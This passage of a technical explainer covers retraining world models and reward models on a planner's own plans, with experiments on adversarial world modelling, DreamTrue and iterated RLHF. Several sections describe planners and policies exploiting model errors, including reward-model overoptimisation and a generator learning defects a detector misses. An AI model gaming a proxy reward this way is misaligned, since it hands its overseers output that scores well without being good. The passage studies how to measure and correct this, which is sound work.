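Suppose the cup in the example tips when pushed faster than 14 centimetres per second. A thousand more pushes at up to 10 would not change the model, but the first planned push, at 15, shows that fast pushes can fail. Suppose the retrained model then puts the tipping point halfway between the fastest push that worked and the slowest that failed. The planner's next pushes are at about 12.5 and 13.75, which work, and 14.4, which tips the cup. Together, the four planned pushes narrow the tipping point to a range of 0.6 centimetres per second and tip the cup twice.

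### Data from the planner's own plans

The argument for this kind of data comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell made it in 2011, when they introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation). A policy trained only on the expert's runs eventually makes a mistake that takes it to a situation the expert never visited. It has no training data there, so it is likely to make another mistake. In DAgger, the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy is retrained on these answers together with all the earlier data.

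Suppose a policy errs in 1% of the situations the expert encounters and never recovers from an error. In a run of 100 steps, it is off course for 37 steps on average. If it has instead learned to recover at once, and errs at the same rate in the situations it reaches itself, it is off course for one step on average.

World models don't need DAgger's expert, because executing a plan records the correct next state at every step. They also need the new data more, because a planner searches for plans that the model overrates. DAgger's guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last, so engineers should keep the earlier versions and compare them.

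### Which plans to execute

Executing the highest-scoring plans tests the model where the planner will use it. It is also the only common choice that would reliably find the error in the cup example, because the models in an ensemble trained on slow pushes all predict that the fast push will work. However, the top plans from one search often resemble each other, so ten trials may all reveal the same error.

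Another option is to execute the plans about which the model is most uncertain, but some uncertainty comes from randomness that more data can't remove. If a robot drops a coin, a good model gives heads and tails equal probability however many drops it has been trained on. Ensemble disagreement is a better guide to which plans to execute, since the members learn to agree on the even odds.

When the aim is to learn, disagreement counts in a plan's favour. Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 5 and a disagreement of 0.5, while plan B has a predicted value of 4 and a disagreement of 3. A pessimistic planner subtracts the disagreement and picks A, which scores 4.5 to B's 1. An engineer collecting data could add it instead and pick B, which scores 7 to A's 5.5. On MMBench2, a planner that sought out one of the model's own warning signals collected data almost as useful for planning as an expert's.

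In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues train a small ensemble to predict the next step and use its disagreement in two ways. They add it to the reward, which draws the policy towards unfamiliar situations, and they discard imagined rollouts in which too many states have unusually high disagreement. Because disagreement normally grows along a rollout, they compare each state's disagreement with the average for the same number of steps ahead.

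In a simulated motorway test, the policy drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, the method it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but was about the same per metre driven. The comparison tests the bonus and the filter together, so it doesn't show how much the exploration contributed.

A reasonable split is to use most trials to test top-scoring plans from varied starting situations and the rest to test plans with both high scores and high disagreement. On a real robot, the second group needs more supervision, because nobody knows what those plans will do.

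### Online and adversarial world modelling

The most direct test of retraining on a planner's own runs gave a disappointing result. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) began with DINO-WM, the world model that CEM exploited on the Wall task. Their planner takes 100 gradient steps to improve a sequence of five actions, executes the first action and plans again. They measured exploitation as the gap between a plan's true cost and its predicted cost. On 50 PointMaze problems, the gap grew as gradient descent continued, because the predicted cost fell without a matching fall in the true cost. CEM had almost no gap on these problems, but its failures on Wall show that it isn't safe in general.

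Online world modelling, one of two retraining methods that Agrawal and colleagues tried, adapts DAgger to world models. It takes the start and end of a recorded run, plans a route between them by gradient descent, executes the planned actions in a simulator and trains the model on the states the simulator produces.

Adversarial world modelling uses only the recorded data. For each recorded latent state z, action a and next state z′, it looks for small changes δ to the state and action that make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the model f to predict z′ anyway:

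minimise over f the average of max ‖ f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′ ‖².

The changes may not exceed a fixed fraction of the normal spread in the data. Finding the exact change that increases the error most would take too long, so the method starts from a random change, takes one gradient step to increase the error, and reduces the result to the limit if it is too large.

The next table gives success rates in per cent, except in the last two rows, which score how closely a rope or a pile of grains matches its target shape, out of 100:

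| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |

Online retraining helped only on PointMaze, while adversarial retraining helped on every task. After adversarial retraining, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on every task except Granular, where it was a point or two behind. Adversarial retraining also improved gradient planning with a second world model, LeWM, from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

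The online method needed 6,000 simulated runs on PushT, 500 on PointMaze and 1,920 on Wall, followed by one pass of training on four B200 graphics processors. The adversarial method needs no simulator but doubles the number of backward passes, which compute gradients. It used eight B200s for PushT and one for PointMaze, where a pass over the data took two hours. For Rope and Granular, a single RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, was enough. Using three gradient steps to search harder for the worst change raised the time on PointMaze to 201 minutes and did not consistently improve planning.

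The time savings come later, during planning. On PushT, the gradient planner took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes on one A100 GPU, whereas CEM took from a few minutes to over half an hour.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main cause of the failures and that more data alone won't make gradient planning work. They point out that online retraining did not reduce the gap. It also left the predicted cost on PushT almost as uneven as before, whereas adversarial retraining smoothed it and removed many of the local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

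The evidence against online retraining is weaker than it appears. On PushT and PointMaze, the online method trained on fewer runs than the adversarial one, and on Wall it trained for one pass instead of two. Each task had only 50 problems, so two methods that both succeeded 76% of the time could have true success rates up to about 17 percentage points apart, if the two sets of attempts are independent. The researchers also measured the gap on PointMaze, the one task where online retraining raised success, so an unchanged gap does not rule out better plans. On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced much of the exploitation to wrongly stored positions. If the new runs stored positions in the same way, adding them would have repeated the fault.

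Adversarial retraining changes the input but keeps the recorded next state as the target. This teaches the model to react less to small changes, which helps a planner that follows gradients. It doesn't extend the training range, because it adds no information about what those changes would really do. For example, the model would not learn from it that a faster push tips the cup. On Wall, overly large changes to the latent state made planning much worse.

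### Failed grasps without real failures

Robot logs contain few failed grasps, and collecting more of them on a real robot is slow. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a video world model on actions that no robot carried out. It takes a recorded movement, shifts the gripper's final position and angle, and calculates the joint movements that would take it there. The world model then generates several videos of the result, all beginning with the recorded image.

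When a world model generates video of a robot movement that was never recorded, there is no real video to compare it with, but some errors are still obvious, such as a cup rising after the gripper closes beside it. Li and colleagues had people mark such defects in videos from eight world models and fine-tuned a vision-language model to estimate the probability of a defect in the robot, in an object or in the contact between them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the world model to produce videos with low defect probabilities. For recorded movements, they also rewarded it for matching the real video.

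Three people checked videos of 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made each video. Defects in the interaction between robot and object fell from 48.1% of videos to 6.3%, and defects in the objects themselves from 31.9% to 3.1%. The gripper still followed the requested path about as closely as before.

This method optimises a world model against a reward model, so the world model could learn to produce defects that the detector misses. The detector agreed with people on only 83% of interaction labels in held-out videos. The human check therefore matters most, and it shows that most of the improvement is real. But it tests whether the videos are plausible, not whether they are accurate. A video in which a good grasp fails in a believable way has no visible defect. The detector's only input is the video, so it can't tell whether the outcome fits the action.

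A separate test compared predicted outcomes with a physics simulator. Four robot policies attempted three two-armed tasks in two visual settings, ten times each, and people judged from the generated videos whether each of the 240 attempts had succeeded:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate (percentage points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Average overestimate (percentage points) | 5.42 | 0.42 |
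| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |

Ctrl-World is another group's world model, so the fall from 12.92 to 7.08 does not isolate the effect of training on altered movements. DreamTrue was also trained on data from the same simulator and used more accurate camera positions. Still, nearly all the difference is in false successes, which the new training was meant to remove.

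The remaining false successes matter more to a planner than to someone comparing policies. If 12 of 144 failures look like successes and a planner scores ten independent plans that would all fail, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 58%, or 86% at Ctrl-World's rate. The four policies had not been optimised against either model, so a planner might well find false successes more often than this.

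### Repeated preference collection

Some errors in a reward model can be fixed without new human judgements. The wrong-drawer error, for example, disappeared when Luo and colleagues re-rendered the scene. For most other errors, engineers repeat the loop with data from people instead of the real system. They ask people to compare the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and optimise the policy again.

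Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds to find out what to carry over from one to the next. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on a sample from all rounds, limited to the size of one round's data, was only slightly better than training on the latest round alone. The advantage may therefore come mostly from the amount of data, since the full set is four times as large by the fourth round. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses would be the right control for separating the effect of more data from the effect of using data from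 several rounds.

Carrying over old reward models helped less than keeping all the data. Averaging the models' scores or parameters did about as well as using only the newest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as keeping all the data, but the planner then has to run every reward model on every response.

Restarting the policy from the original starting point in each round also gave the best results. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward model had improved. Starting partway between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

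Overoptimisation shrank considerably but did not disappear. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. When each round restarted the policy, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL divergence, for every way of combining the data. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. The two models' score distributions still moved apart at high KL divergence, which a comparison of averages can miss.

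The experiments used small models, with a gold model as the judge, so the results are better evidence about what to carry over between rounds than about how many rounds a product needs. They are consistent with the case for collecting data from the planner's own outputs, because each new round of comparisons covers responses the last policy gives, including those that exploited the previous reward model.

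### Built-in physical knowledge

Engineers can also build physical knowledge into a world model. A rigid-body simulator given the cup's shape, weight and friction could predict that a fast push tips it, without any recorded examples. A rule that solid objects can't pass through each other would have prevented the plans in which a ball fell through the bottom of a cup. Such knowledge also applies outside the recorded data, if the rule is right and the engineer has measured the quantities it needs.

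Many video models use a weaker version, in which physics shapes the training but does not constrain the predictions. In *RoboScape*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict both the image and the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. They also tracked the points that moved most and trained the model to represent each point consistently from frame to frame, which is meant to teach it how objects move and deform.

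One test used the world model to evaluate robot policies on a single simulated lifting task. After the model was trained further on that task, the success rates it gave for policies saved at different stages of their training had a correlation of 0.953 with the simulator's, much higher than for two other world models.

Removing both point tracking and depth prediction from the training made the generated videos less responsive to the robot's actions (the score fell from 3.34 to 1.99). But removing only depth prediction raised the score slightly, to 3.49, and the full model's relative depth error (0.360) was no better than that of the version with neither addition (0.357). Point tracking therefore seems to have helped the model follow actions, but the benefit of predicting depth is doubtful.

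These results cover only situations similar to the training data. To show that physical training extends the reliable range, Shang and colleagues would have to leave, for example, all heavy objects or fast movements out of the training data and then test on them. Without such a test, engineers should treat a physics-trained model like any other and check it on the planner's own plans.

### The cost of another round

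Real trials can be dangerous, and the loop is designed to choose plans whose results are uncertain. Running a plan slowly or with soft props reduces the danger but may not reproduce the error the trial was meant to reveal. For example, pushing the cup slowly wouldn't tip it. A physics simulator can screen out some dangerous plans before the real trials, if its errors differ from the world model's.

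Reward models carry less physical risk, but collecting judgements takes time. At a minute per comparison, 1,000 comparisons take about 17 hours of human work each round. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a gold model supplied the judgements instead of people, but four rounds still took about 35 hours on one processor for each random seed, plus 18 hours to score the results.

Old test sets also become less useful, because they don't cover the plans that the planner now chooses. A held-out part of the original log is worth keeping to check whether the retrained model still predicts slow pushes accurately, but each round needs some new test runs that never enter the training data. Scores on the old and new sets should stay separate, because an average over both depends on how many runs each contains.

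Each round also gives the planner a new model with new errors. In the 1,000-plan example, suppose an engineer executes the top plan in each round and retraining corrects only that plan's prediction. On average, the engineer would execute about eight overrated far plans before the best near plan had the highest prediction. Retraining is much faster if the model generalises from each failure, for example by learning that its predictions for far plans are usually too high.

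### When to stop

Engineers can base the decision to stop on the gap between predicted and realised value on new plans. Before the first round, they choose a tolerance, which is the largest average overestimate they can accept. In each round, they then do the following:

1. Run the planner from new starting situations, with the full search budget it will have in use.
2. Execute n of the resulting plans to the end without replanning, and record each plan's predicted value minus its realised value.
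3. Calculate the average gap and its upper 95% limit, which for 20 plans is the average + 1.73 × standard deviation / √20.
4. Stop if the upper limit is below the tolerance and the realised value is no worse than in earlier rounds.
5. Otherwise, add the executed plans to the training data and retrain.

The same trials can serve first as test data and then as training data, as long as the engineer records the gap before retraining. The measurement should exclude plans chosen for high disagreement, because the planner would not normally pick them.

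Here is an invented example with 20 plans per round, values from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 5:

| Round | Predicted value | Realised value | Average gap | Standard deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 51 | 31 | 20 | 38.7 |
| 2 | 78 | 63 | 15 | 15 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 76 | 70 | 6 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 73 | 2 | 7 | 4.7 |

The predicted value falls in every round, which would look like failure to someone who saw only the model's scores. The loop stops after round 4. Checking after every round gives the model several chances to pass by luck, so the engineer should confirm the result with another 20 plans before relying on it.

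The condition on realised value is needed because a planner that does nothing can have a gap of zero. Success can also rise without the gap shrinking, as it did on PointMaze after online retraining. If the gap stays above the tolerance for two rounds without shrinking, more data of the same kind probably won't help. The engineer then has to restrict the planner, change the model or look for a fault in the data.

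A small average gap also does not rule out rare, severe failures. If none of 20 plans fails badly, the true rate of bad failures could still be as high as 14%, and it takes 59 plans without a bad failure to lower that limit to 5%. Estimating the average gap takes many more trials when each trial gives only success or failure. If the true gap is zero and the success rate is 50%, it typically takes about 270 trials to bring the upper limit on the gap below 5 percentage points.

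Engineers can check a reward model by comparing people's actual preferences with those its scores imply. Suppose the new policy's responses score 2 points higher than the starting policy's, which implies that people will prefer them 88% of the time. If people prefer them only 65% of the time on new prompts, the gap is 23 percentage points and the reward model needs another round of training.
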